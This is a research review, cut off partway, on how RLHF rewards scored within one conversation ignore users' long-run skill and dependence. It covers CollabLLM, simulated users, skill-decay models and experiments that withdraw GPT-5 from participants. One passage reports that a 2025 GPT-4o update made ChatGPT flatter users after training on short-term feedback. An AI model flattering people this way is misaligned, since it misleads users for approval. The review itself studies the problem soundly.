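# Single-Conversation Rewards and Users' Long-Run Skill and Independence

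## How conversations are scored, and what the score leaves out

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are large language models, programs that learn to predict text from very large amounts of writing. Developers then train them further to make them useful in conversation. During this training, the model answers a request, a person or another program gives the answer a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. Researchers call this score the reward. It usually covers one reply, or at most one conversation.

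People use assistants for much longer than a single conversation. Someone who brings a similar spreadsheet problem to an assistant every week may learn the method. They may also stop practising and lose a skill they had, or depend on the help so much that an outage stops their work. The rewards from those weekly conversations don't measure any of this directly. It is unclear whether a single-conversation reward could still account for these effects if it had the right components, or whether training has to use several conversations together.

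### One reply at a time

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to the same prompt. From these rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. For each pair in which a contractor preferred reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$, the training minimises

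$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap between two rewards then stands for the odds that a contractor would prefer one reply to the other. In the last step the language model practises against the reward model. It gets a prompt, writes a reply and receives its number, and there the episode ends. The next prompt is a fresh random draw.

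Contractors preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model over 100 times larger. But they had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the people who wrote them wanted. For a time the contractors also marked whether a reply was potentially harmful, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the replies. Raters who cannot judge how one reply will be used also cannot judge how a year of such replies would affect someone's ability to write.

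Asking real users does not solve this by itself. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains why an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter people. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users in training, and it says it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### From replies to conversations

A reward's horizon is the period over which consequences count towards it. In InstructGPT, the horizon was one reply. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) observed in *Regressing the Relative Future* that most RLHF methods used the same horizon even for long dialogues, and blamed this for models' poor planning over many turns.

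*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Lang and colleagues, 2024) models a conversation as $H$ steps. At each step the assistant sees everything so far and replies, and the user's response produces the next state. Ordinary RLHF is the case $H=1$. When an assistant lacks the information to answer well, it might do better to ask the user for details. But a rater who sees only that turn can hardly tell, because the value of the question depends on what the user says next and what the assistant then does with it. Shani and colleagues therefore collect preferences between two complete conversations.

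The main test was a simulated lesson in which one language model taught a topic and another played the student. Models trained on comparisons of whole conversations did better than models trained turn by turn. Even in this lesson, the feedback came from judging the two conversations against written principles of effective teaching, not from testing the simulated student.

### CollabLLM: a conversation-level reward in full

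A conversation-level reward is a single training score computed from one whole conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, write out every part of theirs, which makes it a good case to work through. They wanted an assistant that finds out what the user is after before it starts producing text. They define the multiturn-aware reward of a reply $m$, in slightly simplified notation, as

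$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, $h$ is the conversation up to the user's latest message, and $f$ is one possible continuation after the reply. $R^*$ is the score of the resulting conversation, and $\mathbb{E}_f$ is the average over possible continuations. A reply's score is therefore the average score of the conversations it could lead to. Wu and colleagues estimated this average by sampling three continuations per reply, each at most two turns long.

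They approximate the score itself by a sum of three terms:

$$R^*(t \mid g) \simeq S(\mathrm{Extract}(t), y_g) - \min[\lambda \cdot \mathrm{TokenCount}(t),\, 1] + R_{\mathrm{LLM}}(t)$$

- Task success, $S$, compares the final solution extracted from the conversation with a reference solution $y_g$. For a maths problem this means whether the answer is right, for code whether it passes its tests, and for a document how closely its wording matches an existing article.
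- The token penalty charges for length. Tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write, and the penalty can never exceed 1. With the setting for maths and code ($\lambda = 0.0005$) it reaches that ceiling at 2,000 tokens.
- $R_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ is a rating between 0 and 1 from another language model, which judges how interactive and engaging the assistant was.

In one CollabLLM example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model immediately writes one that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. CollabLLM first asks which tokenizer the user wants and how to handle errors. A judge of single replies rates the immediate answer as more helpful, but the multiturn-aware reward is much higher for the questions because they lead to working code two turns later.

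Wu and colleagues then tested CollabLLM in a study of 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant wrote a blog post, a short piece of fiction or a personal statement over at least eight turns with one of three assistants. Participants rated the experience every three turns, and the document and the whole interaction at the end, all from 1 to 10. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Participants' comments fit these gains. One liked that the assistant kept "making you think of things you never thought of".

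Wu and colleagues did not ask participants to write anything afterward without the assistant, so the study cannot show whether their own writing had improved, worsened or stayed the same. The reward has no term for this either. By "long-term" collaboration, Wu and colleagues mean later turns of the same conversation. They instructed one of the comparison assistants to focus on the user's long-term goal and foresee how its reply would shape "the next few turns". Conversations in the study lasted 28 minutes on average, including breaks.

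The omission could affect what the training favours. Suppose an assistant gives a correct solution to a maths problem in a 600-token conversation, while in another conversation it gives hints until the user solves the same problem, which takes 1,400 tokens. Task success is 1 in both, since the formula doesn't consider who solved the problem. The length penalties are 0.3 and 0.7, so the conversation with hints needs an interactivity rating 0.4 higher to get the same total score. It might well get one, since the judge's instructions reserve top marks for an assistant that "significantly enhances understanding and problem-solving". But the judge reads only the transcript, which can look much the same whether the user has grasped the method or is just following along agreeably.

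### Simulated users

CollabLLM needs someone to play the user when it continues the conversation from each candidate reply. Asking real people to do this would cost far too much, so Wu and colleagues use a simulated user during training, played by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. For writing tasks, the model received the document that the user supposedly wanted, with instructions to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and put in little effort.

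Simulated users are doubtful stand-ins for people. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that models built as assistants simulate users poorly because they are too cooperative and too clear, and that the problem is worse in better assistants. When Naous and colleagues replaced an assistant model playing the user with a model trained on real users' messages, GPT-4o's success rate on coding and maths conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

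This weakness also affects training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained otherwise identical assistants with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare them on writing tasks, following the CollabLLM study's protocol. The assistant trained with a role-playing model won 51% of comparisons against its untrained starting point, no detectable gain. The one trained with a simulator fine-tuned on human messages won 58%. The study used a different training algorithm and scoring rubric from CollabLLM, so this is not a failed replication. But it suggests that a high score with a role-played user is weak evidence even of how much real people will like the assistant in the same conversation.

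Researchers are now working on better simulators. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains an assistant to maximise its average rating across the turns of a conversation, and in some runs the simulated user supplies the ratings. *MIMESIS* (2026) also computes task rewards from conversations with a learned simulator. This work makes simulated conversations more realistic, but long-run effects pose a more basic problem. Wu and colleagues define their simulator as a function from the conversation so far to the user's next message. This simulated user does not exist outside the conversation, so it has no skill that could grow or fade from one conversation to the next. Some researchers have built tutors whose reward depends on what a simulated student can do alone, but the rewards for CollabLLM and its successors do not.

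### Doing well with help, and learning

Aided performance is how well a person does a task with the assistant available, and unaided performance is how well the same person does that kind of task without it. The task-success term in CollabLLM's reward measures aided performance, and so do the participants' ratings of their finished documents.

A high score for a single conversation may not mean that the user has gained lasting skill. Psychologists have studied a closely related question for decades, which is whether performance during practice predicts learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews this work. It defines performance as what an observer can measure during practice or straight after it, and learning as the relatively lasting changes that allow a person to remember a skill later and use it in new situations. It concludes that performance is often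 an unreliable guide to learning, and that some ways of practising improve one while worsening the other.

The experiments on physical guidance come closest to the case of an assistant. In a 1968 experiment, people practised following a moving target with a joystick, some while another person guided their movements. The guided group did better in training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later, with no guide, it did worse than the unguided group and no better than people who had only watched. Similar reversals occur in schoolwork. Students practising how to find the volumes of four kinds of solid solved more problems during practice when the problems were grouped by kind, but a week later, students who had practised them in mixed order did better.

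The reversal is sometimes small. In a 1978 experiment on memorising words, people who had studied a list repeatedly recalled 50% of it after five minutes, while people who had spent the time testing themselves recalled 28%. Two days later the figures were 23% and 25%, so the early advantage of repeated study had disappeared.

Satisfaction can mislead in the same way. The British postal service once trained its workers to type postcodes. Those who spread their practice over more days remembered the keystrokes better in the long run, but they were less happy with their training because they felt, correctly at the time, that they were falling behind. A reward based on their ratings would have favoured the training schedule that led to worse long-run memory.

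Soderstrom and Bjork's review gives reason not to infer a lasting benefit from a good session. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), from the Technical University of Munich, reports the same gap with AI. AI support improved programming students' performance on the task but made no significant difference to their conceptual understanding. These findings don't show that AI assistants make people less able. The people in the review's experiments were there to learn, whereas someone who wants a cover letter by noon may not care to. Making a task harder doesn't help in itself either, since Soderstrom and Bjork note that a difficulty the learner can't overcome stops being useful.

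### Three possible answers

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts current AI systems with a mentor, who puts a person's growth ahead of immediate results. What would a training reward have to contain for an assistant to behave more like a mentor when the user needs one?

Measuring users' long-run skill may add nothing new to conversation scores. The assistants that score best within a conversation may also leave users the most capable, or the lasting effects may be too small to be worth training for. If so, ranking assistants by today's conversation scores should give roughly the same order as ranking them by what their users can later do unaided.

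It may instead be that one conversation is enough, provided the reward includes the right measurement at its end. A developer could add a terminal value, a term for the future worth of the state in which the conversation leaves the user:

$$R^*(t \mid g) + V(s_{\mathrm{end}})$$

where $s_{\mathrm{end}}$ is that state, including what the user now knows and can do, and $V$ is an estimate of what it is worth later on. A short exercise without the assistant might supply the estimate. Training would never have to follow anyone for months, as long as the exercise predicts well enough how they will be doing by then.

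Alternatively, the reward may have to draw on several sessions, mainly because an assistant can affect people's habits. Two assistants could leave people equally able at the end of a first session, yet one could make them more inclined to hand over the next problem without trying it themselves. The resulting loss of practice would take weeks to show. A test at the end of the first session would catch it only if the test also measured that inclination, and if the inclination predicted what people went on to do.

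## Mathematical models of skill and reliance over repeated use

In principle, a reward computed at the end of one conversation can lead to exactly the behaviour that is best over hundreds of them. The reward needs one extra term, and nearly all of the difficulty is in getting that term right.

### What the one-conversation objective omits

Suppose a person uses an assistant for many sessions. Let $s_k$ be the user's state at the start of session $k$, which includes what they can do alone and how inclined they are to try. The assistant conducts the session in some way $a_k$, the session earns a score $r(s_k, a_k)$, and the user comes out in a new state $s_{k+1}$. Tasks that the user later does without any assistant count as sessions too, with a score but nothing for the assistant to choose. A developer who cared about the whole sequence would maximise

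$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1}\, r(s_k, a_k)\Big]$$

where $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, gives later sessions less weight. Training on a conversation-level reward maximises each $r(s_k, a_k)$ separately, as if the next session would begin with a new person.

Now let $V(s)$ be the largest total that anyone could still obtain, from now on, with a user in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, the basic identity of dynamic programming:

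$$V(s) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the state after the session. The user's value at the start, $V(s)$, is the same whatever the assistant does next, so subtracting it changes no decision. The best way to conduct the session is therefore the one that maximises

$$r(s,a) + \big(\gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)\big)$$

The one-conversation objective leaves out the term in large brackets, which is the change in the user's future value over the session. This omission does no harm if every way of conducting the session changes that value by the same amount, but it does when the behaviour that scores best in the current session also leaves the user worse off later.

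In an invented example, an assistant can either answer a question outright or coach the user through it. Answering scores 0.95 now and leaves the user's skill at 0.55. Coaching scores 0.80, because the result is a bit worse, but leaves skill at 0.70. The user then does $n$ similar tasks alone and gets a score equal to their skill level on each, with no further learning or forgetting. Without discounting, the totals are $0.95 + 0.55n$ for answering and $0.80 + 0.70n$ for coaching, so coaching has the higher total if the user does more than one later task.

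| Later unaided tasks | Answer | Coach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 6.45 | 7.80 |

Coaching wins as soon as the user must do more than one later task unaided. A conversation-level reward picks "Answer" in every row.

### Putting the missing value back

Adding the terminal value introduced earlier, here $\gamma V(s_{\mathrm{end}})$, to the conversation's score fixes this. With two unaided tasks to come and no discounting, the terminal value is 1.10 for a user with skill 0.55 and 1.40 for a user with skill 0.70. Adding these to the session scores gives 2.05 and 2.20, so the developer now chooses coaching, even without following the user beyond the first session.

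The general argument works backwards from the last session. Nothing follows that session, so its score alone determines the right choice, which in turn determines the value of each state the session could start in. In the session before, the right choice is the one that maximises the score plus the value of the state it leads to, and the same step repeats back to the first session. The calculation never needs to look more than one session ahead, provided it has the correct $V$. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) states the same result for software agents that learn partly from an expert: with a perfect estimate of future costs, the best policy for the whole problem is the one that optimises a single step.

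There is a well-known theorem that could seem to contradict this. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a developer can add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward at every step, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, without changing which policy is best. If such a term never changes the best policy, adding a terminal value looks pointless. But the theorem has conditions, which *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) restates: the process must run forever or finish in an absorbing state, one that it never leaves. When training stops after $H$ steps, the added terms cancel except for the first and last, and the total changes by

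$$\gamma^H \Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The final state $s_H$ depends on what the assistant did, so the best policy can change, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out. This is a problem for most uses of the technique, but it is intended here because the leftover term makes the assistant's reward depend on the state in which it leaves the user. A developer who added bonuses for apparent learning during the conversation but set $\Phi$ to zero at its end would accidentally cancel this effect.

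The obstacles are therefore observing $s_{\mathrm{end}}$, which a transcript shows poorly, and estimating its value $V$, rather than the horizon itself. Errors in $V$ can reverse the ranking of two behaviours. In the example with two later tasks, if the estimate of $V$ is 0.08 too low for the coached user and 0.08 too high for the other one, the totals become 2.12 for coaching and 2.13 for answering, so the wrong behaviour scores higher. Over long sequences, such errors can recur at every session. Sun and colleagues show that if the value estimate is off by $\varepsilon$, the total loss can be of the order of $\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 19 times $\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.95$. Optimising over $k$ steps before applying the same flawed estimate reduces the bound to the order of $\varepsilon\gamma^k/(1-\gamma^k)$, or about 3.4 times $\varepsilon$ for $k = 5$. Training across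 a few sessions can therefore partly compensate for a poor estimate of $V$.

### What skill is worth depends on later help

In the example, the user did every later task alone. Suppose instead that the assistant is unavailable for a fraction $q$ of the $n$ later tasks, and that when it is available, the user's skill doesn't affect the score. The extra skill then raises the score only on tasks done without the assistant, and coaching gives the higher total score when $qn$ exceeds 1. If the assistant is unavailable one time in fifty, the user needs more than 50 later tasks for the extra skill to outweigh the lower score today.

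Far fewer later tasks are needed if skilled people also get more out of the assistant. If the aided score rises by 0.1 for each full point of skill, each later task returns $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.1 = 0.118$ per point of skill, and nine later tasks are enough. The later assistant's behaviour also matters. If next week's session would raise a user's skill from 0.55 to 0.70 anyway, the advantage of having coached today ends next week. $V$ therefore depends on the later assistant as well as the user, so a developer who releases a more reliable model, or one that teaches more, changes the correct terminal value for the old model's conversations.

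*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) builds this into a two-period model of a firm whose workers are less productive than its AI system. The firm decides how much of the work to route through the workers. Involving them reduces output now but builds skill, and after the second period the model assigns the remaining skill a value $B$, which is a terminal value in the sense used here. A more reliable AI, which fails less often, makes the human fallback less necessary. Yet the firm may involve workers most at intermediate reliability, because in the model they learn best beside a system that mostly works and occasionally fails. The best level of involvement also depends on whether $B$ is the skill's value to the firm or to the worker. Workers can take their skill to another employer, so the firm that gave up output to build it doesn't get all of its value.

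Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, derive a price for skill explicitly. In their model practice moves a worker toward a personal ceiling, handing work to AI lets skill fade, and both happen at a rate $\kappa$. In the simplest case, where AI helps novices and experts equally, one extra unit of skill is worth

$$V'(S) = \frac{1}{\delta + \kappa}$$

where $\delta$ is the rate at which the person deciding discounts the future. With $\kappa = 0.3$ a year, skill is worth 2.5 per unit to someone who discounts at 10% a year, and about 1.6 to a manager who discounts at 33% because they expect to move on in three years. In a variant where experts gain more from AI than novices, the manager has the worker use AI for 26% of the work while the worker would have chosen 14%, and the worker's skill settles at 0.75 of its ceiling instead of 0.86.

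A correct terminal value does not always protect skill. In Caosun and Aral's model, if the three parameters that describe the tool are set to 1, with a skill ceiling of 1 and a 10% discount rate, the best plan is to delegate one eighth of the work. Skill then settles at 0.875 and output ends up 1.6% below its level without AI. This plan is optimal because the gains come early, making total discounted output 10.16, against 10.00 without the tool. For other settings, full delegation is best, even though skill then goes to zero. A developer who optimised the long-run objective perfectly would therefore sometimes train an assistant that makes people less skilled.

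### Skill and delegation moving together

The decision-maker in Caosun and Aral's model plans years ahead. Most people probably decide how much to rely on a chatbot more crudely, by noticing what works. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) works out the consequences of deciding this way.

Their model follows two quantities over a long run of similar tasks. Skill, $\theta$, runs from 0 to 1 and determines how well the person does alone. Delegation, $p$, is the share of tasks they hand to the AI. The AI has a fixed skill $\theta_a$ on the same scale, and the loss on any task is the squared distance from perfect, so $(1-\theta)^2$ for the person and $(1-\theta_a)^2$ for the AI. Skill changes at the rate

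$$\dot\theta = \theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta\, p\,\theta\big]$$

The first term in the square brackets is learning. It grows with the share of tasks the person does alone, $1-p$, and with how much they have left to learn, $1-\theta$. The second is forgetting, which grows with the share they delegate and with how much skill they have to lose; $\Delta$ sets its strength. The factor $\theta(1-\theta)$ keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows all change near either end. Delegation changes at the rate

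$$\dot p = \kappa\, p(1-p)\,(L_{\mathrm{person}} - L_{\mathrm{AI}})$$

where the two $L$ terms are the losses of the person and the AI. If the person's loss is the larger one, they delegate more, and if it is smaller they delegate less. Here $\kappa$ is the speed of that adjustment (Caosun and Aral use the same letter for something else). Nothing in this second equation refers to the future. People in the model respond only to which way of working currently does better.

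It helps to freeze delegation first. If a person always hands over the share $p_0$, only the skill equation is left, and skill settles where learning and forgetting balance:

$$\theta^\infty = \frac{1-p_0}{1-p_0+\Delta p_0}$$

With $\Delta = 2$, Huang and Vishnoi's default, someone who delegates 20% of tasks ends at a skill of 0.67, and someone who delegates 30% ends at 0.54, regardless of starting skill. If people behaved this way, the effect of a single bad session on skill would wear off as long as the share of tasks they delegate stayed the same.

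Once delegation responds to performance, that stability disappears. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the pair of equations has two stable resting points. At one the person has full skill and delegates nothing. At the other they delegate everything and have no skill left. Between the two lies a saddle point, a balance that holds only for someone placed on it exactly or approaching it along one particular curve. It lies at a skill of $\theta_a$ and a delegation level of

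$$p^\dagger = \frac{1}{1+\Delta\,\theta_a/(1-\theta_a)}$$

At the default parameters ($\theta_a = 0.5$, $\kappa = 3$, $\Delta = 2$), this point is a skill of 0.5 and delegation of one third. The person is exactly as good as the AI, so they have no reason to change how much they delegate, and they learn as much from the two thirds of tasks they do alone as they forget by delegating the rest. If they are slightly worse than the AI, they delegate more, practise less and fall further behind, while if they are slightly better, they delegate less, practise more and get further ahead.

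The curve that leads into the saddle point divides all possible starting positions into those that end in full skill and those that end in none. The curve rises with skill, so a beginner has to delegate much less than an expert to end in full skill. In numerical solutions at the default settings, a person who starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 20% of tasks at first overtakes the AI, gradually stops delegating and approaches full skill. A person who starts with the same skill but delegates 30% at first improves for a while, peaks below 0.45 and then declines toward zero. If that person had kept delegating 30%, their skill would have reached 0.54.

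These two people would get the same score on a skill test today, so if people behave as this model describes, $V(s_{\mathrm{end}})$ must depend on the inclination to delegate as well as on skill. $V$ also changes sharply near the dividing curve, so small measurement errors there can cause large errors in its estimated value.

### Short-run gains and more capable AI

The person who starts at a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% is better off at first, with an average loss of 0.327 against 0.36 if they did everything alone. But they also learn less than a third as fast as they would without the AI. Huang and Vishnoi prove that for anyone who starts below the AI's level, the advantage ends permanently after a finite time, at the latest by the time the same person practising alone would have caught up with the AI. People on the high-skill side of the curve lag behind where they would have been without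 the AI but approach the same full skill in the end, while for people on the low-skill side the shortfall is permanent.

In the model, a better AI makes this problem harder to notice or avoid. Delegation looks good for longer, since a person practising alone from a skill of 0.4 needs 0.74 units of the model's time to match an AI of skill 0.5, but 10.9 units to match one of skill 0.9. A better AI also lowers the dividing curve, so more starting positions lead to the low-skill end. Under the delegation equation, people cut back only once they outperform the AI, and a stronger AI delays that point while their practice time shrinks. Someone who starts with a skill of 0.8 and delegates 20% of tasks ends up fully skilled with an AI of skill 0.5. With an AI of skill 0.8, they lose their skill, because the limit on their initial delegation falls to 11%. The curve passes through any starting position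 short of the extremes at some level of AI capability.

However, "worse in the long run" depends on the model's assumption that anyone who practises alone eventually becomes perfect, while the AI never does. This assumption deserves more attention than the paper gives it. A person who delegates everything is stuck with the AI's loss of $(1-\theta_a)^2$, which is 0.25 for an AI of skill 0.5 but only 0.01 for one of skill 0.9. As AI improves, more people lose their skill, but each loses less output as a result. If the AI were better than the person could ever become, delegating everything would permanently raise output, and Caosun and Aral's model includes a region where this happens. The person would still lose the ability to cope when the assistant is missing or wrong. Huang and Vishnoi's loss function gives that ability no weight because their AI is always available.

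Other parts of the result are more robust. There are still two outcomes with a boundary between them when Huang and Vishnoi add noise to the delegation equation, split skill in two, change the loss function, or let people misjudge the AI, though several of these variants are supported by simulation rather than proof. In the variant closest to a helpful assistant, people learn from AI output while they delegate, with strength $\beta$. The low-skill outcome then rises from zero to $\beta\theta_a/(\beta+\Delta)$. If $\beta$ equals $\Delta$, the rate at which disuse erodes skill, and the AI's skill $\theta_a$ is 0.9, the low-skill outcome is 0.45. If $\beta$ is much larger than $\Delta$, it comes close to the AI's own level, so the severity of the low-skill outcome could depend on how much the assistant teaches.

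Caosun and Aral find such a split even when people plan ahead optimally, if AI replaces expertise more than it rewards it. With a skill ceiling of 5 and their chosen parameters, workers who start below about 1.67 lose all their skill, and those who start above it reach the ceiling. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) derive the long-run loss from a different mechanism. People in their model choose how much effort to make, effort builds skill, and better AI makes effort less worthwhile. At any given skill, more assistance raises output, but it also shifts people toward lower skill, so total output can fall. They report that most of their findings hold when people look ahead.

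Foresight still helps in Huang and Vishnoi's setting. They consider a constant penalty $\lambda$ that people mentally add to the loss from delegating, and suggest that a training objective that rewards practice might have the same effect. Adding the penalty is equivalent to underestimating the AI's skill. At the default settings, a penalty of 0.11 makes an AI of skill 0.5 as attractive as one of skill 0.4, which is enough to move the person who started at 0.4 and 30% to the high-skill side.

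### When AI makes people acquire more skill

In all of these models, AI weakens the reasons to learn. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) shows that AI can also strengthen them, through a mechanism unrelated to good teaching. The paper studies a junior researcher who finds it hard to resist quick results.

In each period the researcher picks a short project, which pays 1 now if it succeeds, or a long one, which pays more but only in the next period. Call the long project's discounted payoff $G$. A skilled researcher always succeeds. An unskilled one succeeds with probability $p_N$ alone and with a higher probability $p_A$ if the AI does the work. Working alone allows the researcher to become skilled, while using the AI keeps them unskilled. Passing up an immediate payoff takes self-control, which costs

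$$\alpha(\tau - r)^2$$

where $r$ is the immediate payoff of the option they choose, $\tau$ is the best immediate payoff on offer, and $\alpha$ measures how hard they find it to resist. The AI raises $\tau$ for an unskilled researcher whether or not they use it.

Three of the effects that Fudenberg and Levine identify fit the usual worry. In "blowing off", the researcher has the AI do the long project and learns nothing from it. In "discouragement", they drop the long project for a short one done by AI. In "reversal", they switch to the short project but do it themselves, because the easy payoff nearby makes the long one too hard to stick with. The fourth effect, "encouragement", works in the opposite direction. As an example, let $p_N = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.8$, $G = 4$ and $\alpha = 3.6$.

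Without AI, an unskilled researcher who takes the long project gets $0.5 \times 4 - 3.6 \times 0.5^2 = 1.1$ per period. A skilled researcher could get 4 from the long project, but resisting the short project's certain payoff of 1 would subtract 3.6, so they take the short project and get 1. Because skill makes the short project more tempting, the researcher prefers to stay unskilled. With AI, an unskilled researcher who has it do the long project gets $0.8 \times 4 - 3.6 \times 0.8^2 \approx 0.90$, since they now have to resist a payoff of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Being skilled is now better than staying unskilled, so a patient enough researcher (with a discount factor above about 0.87 in this example) accepts one poor period of working alone to acquire the skill and gets 1 per period afterwards.

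The AI has increased the researcher's skill but made them worse off, lowering their payoff from 1.1 per period to below 1. Fudenberg and Levine state explicitly that encouragement lowers the researcher's welfare. This case is awkward for reward designers because it would count as a success under a terminal value based only on skill.

The result needs rather special conditions. The delayed payoff must be large (Fudenberg and Levine's sufficient condition requires it to exceed $1/p_N + 1/p_A$), and the cost of self-control must fall in a middle range. They note that reversal disappears if this cost grows in proportion to the temptation instead of its square. In the basic model, encouragement then disappears too, because without AI an unskilled researcher's best payoff would be exactly $p_N$ times a skilled one's, and nobody would choose to stay unskilled. The basic model also assumes that using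 AI completely prevents unskilled researchers from learning. Fudenberg and Levine relax this in a more general version. In one of their examples, AI raises an unskilled researcher's chance of success from 10% to 90% but lowers the chance of becoming skilled only from 100% to 99%, so using the AI is the right choice however patient the researcher is.

### How far the models meet data

These models have little connection to measured behaviour so far. Fudenberg and Levine's paper is purely theoretical. Caosun and Aral choose illustrative parameters, and acknowledge that their model excludes both AI use that builds skill and new skills people may gain from working with AI. They also say that nobody yet has a practical way to tell whether a given workplace is in the harmful range. Huang and Vishnoi describe their equations as a guide to qualitative behaviour. The models' structure is plausible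 enough to show that short-run gains can lead to long-run losses, but the size of any effect is unknown, as is the number of people near a tipping point, if there is one.

Huang and Vishnoi describe how to estimate and test their model. They measure delegation as the share of tasks a person hands over, and estimate skill from the person's losses on tasks done alone. In an illustration using invented data for four periods of 50 tasks each, they get a forgetting strength of about 2.4 and a saddle point at less than 10% delegation. Real users choose which tasks to keep for themselves, probably the ones they find easy, so their results on those tasks may overstate their skill. Huang and Vishnoi therefore recommend randomly choosing some tasks that the person has to do without AI. They also name findings that would count against their mechanism, including that early reliance makes no difference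 to later skill among people who began equally skilled, and that a person's position relative to the estimated curve fails to predict how well they later work alone.

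## Online experiments that withdraw the assistant after one sitting

Huang and Vishnoi's advice to set people some tasks without AI is easiest to follow within a single sitting. In a withdrawal test, researchers give one randomly chosen group an assistant for part of the session, then take it away and set the same final problems for that group and for people who never had the assistant. Because assignment is random, a reliable difference in the final scores must come from how the researchers treated the two groups. It is harder to tell whether the difference reflects lost skill, or just missed practice and annoyance at losing the tool.

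### Fractions and reading with GPT-5

Liu and colleagues ran three such experiments through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first, 354 people in the United States worked through 15 fraction problems in about 13 minutes. For the first 12, the AI group had GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, in a sidebar, while the control group worked alone. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get a correct result. The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The instructions had said that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones.

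Anyone who gave a wrong answer saw the correct solution. People could also skip a problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved. Since guessing carried no penalty, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone has stopped trying. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 73% and skipped 11%.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a serious flaw in those figures. They excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Someone who couldn't add fractions would be excluded from the control group but could stay in the AI group by copying answers. The exclusions removed about a quarter of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, which therefore kept more of its weakest members. This could explain the entire gap. If the excluded people had solved none of the test problems,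 the average for everyone originally assigned would be about 0.55 in both groups. That is the extreme case, but people who can't solve three problems out of 12 probably wouldn't have solved many of the last three.

The second experiment, with 667 people, corrected this problem. Everyone first did three one-step problems without help, and Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved none of them or failed the attention check. This time they excluded similar shares of both groups, 11.7% with AI and 12.9% without. The control group also got a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the three opening problems and disappeared when the AI group lost access to GPT-5. After 11 practice problems, the AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group solved 77%. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time.

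The gap is less than half the size of the first one and amounts to one more unsolved problem for every five or six people. It persists among people who had solved all three opening problems (0.78 against 0.85). The skip rates were 0.10 and 0.07, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.239). Liu and colleagues suggest that the average hides differences in how people used the AI. They may be right, but the better-controlled of the two fraction experiments did not show that AI makes people give up more.

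The third experiment tested reading comprehension. Each four-option question gave the 201 participants two short texts and asked how the writer of one would respond to the other. Participants answered one opening question, five practice questions with or without GPT-5, and three test questions without it. The control group had a sidebar of reading tips, which was also removed before the test. The AI group answered 76% of the test questions correctly and the control group 89%. Skip rates were 8% and 1%, counting any answer given within five seconds as a skip because nobody could have read the texts that fast. Both differences were statistically significant, and remained so when Liu and colleagues dropped the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size. The evidence for reduced persistence therefore comes mostly from this experiment, which had about 85 people in each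 group after exclusions.

### People who asked for answers

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. In this group, 61% said they had mainly got answers from it, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% said they had not used it. Those who mainly got answers solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group.

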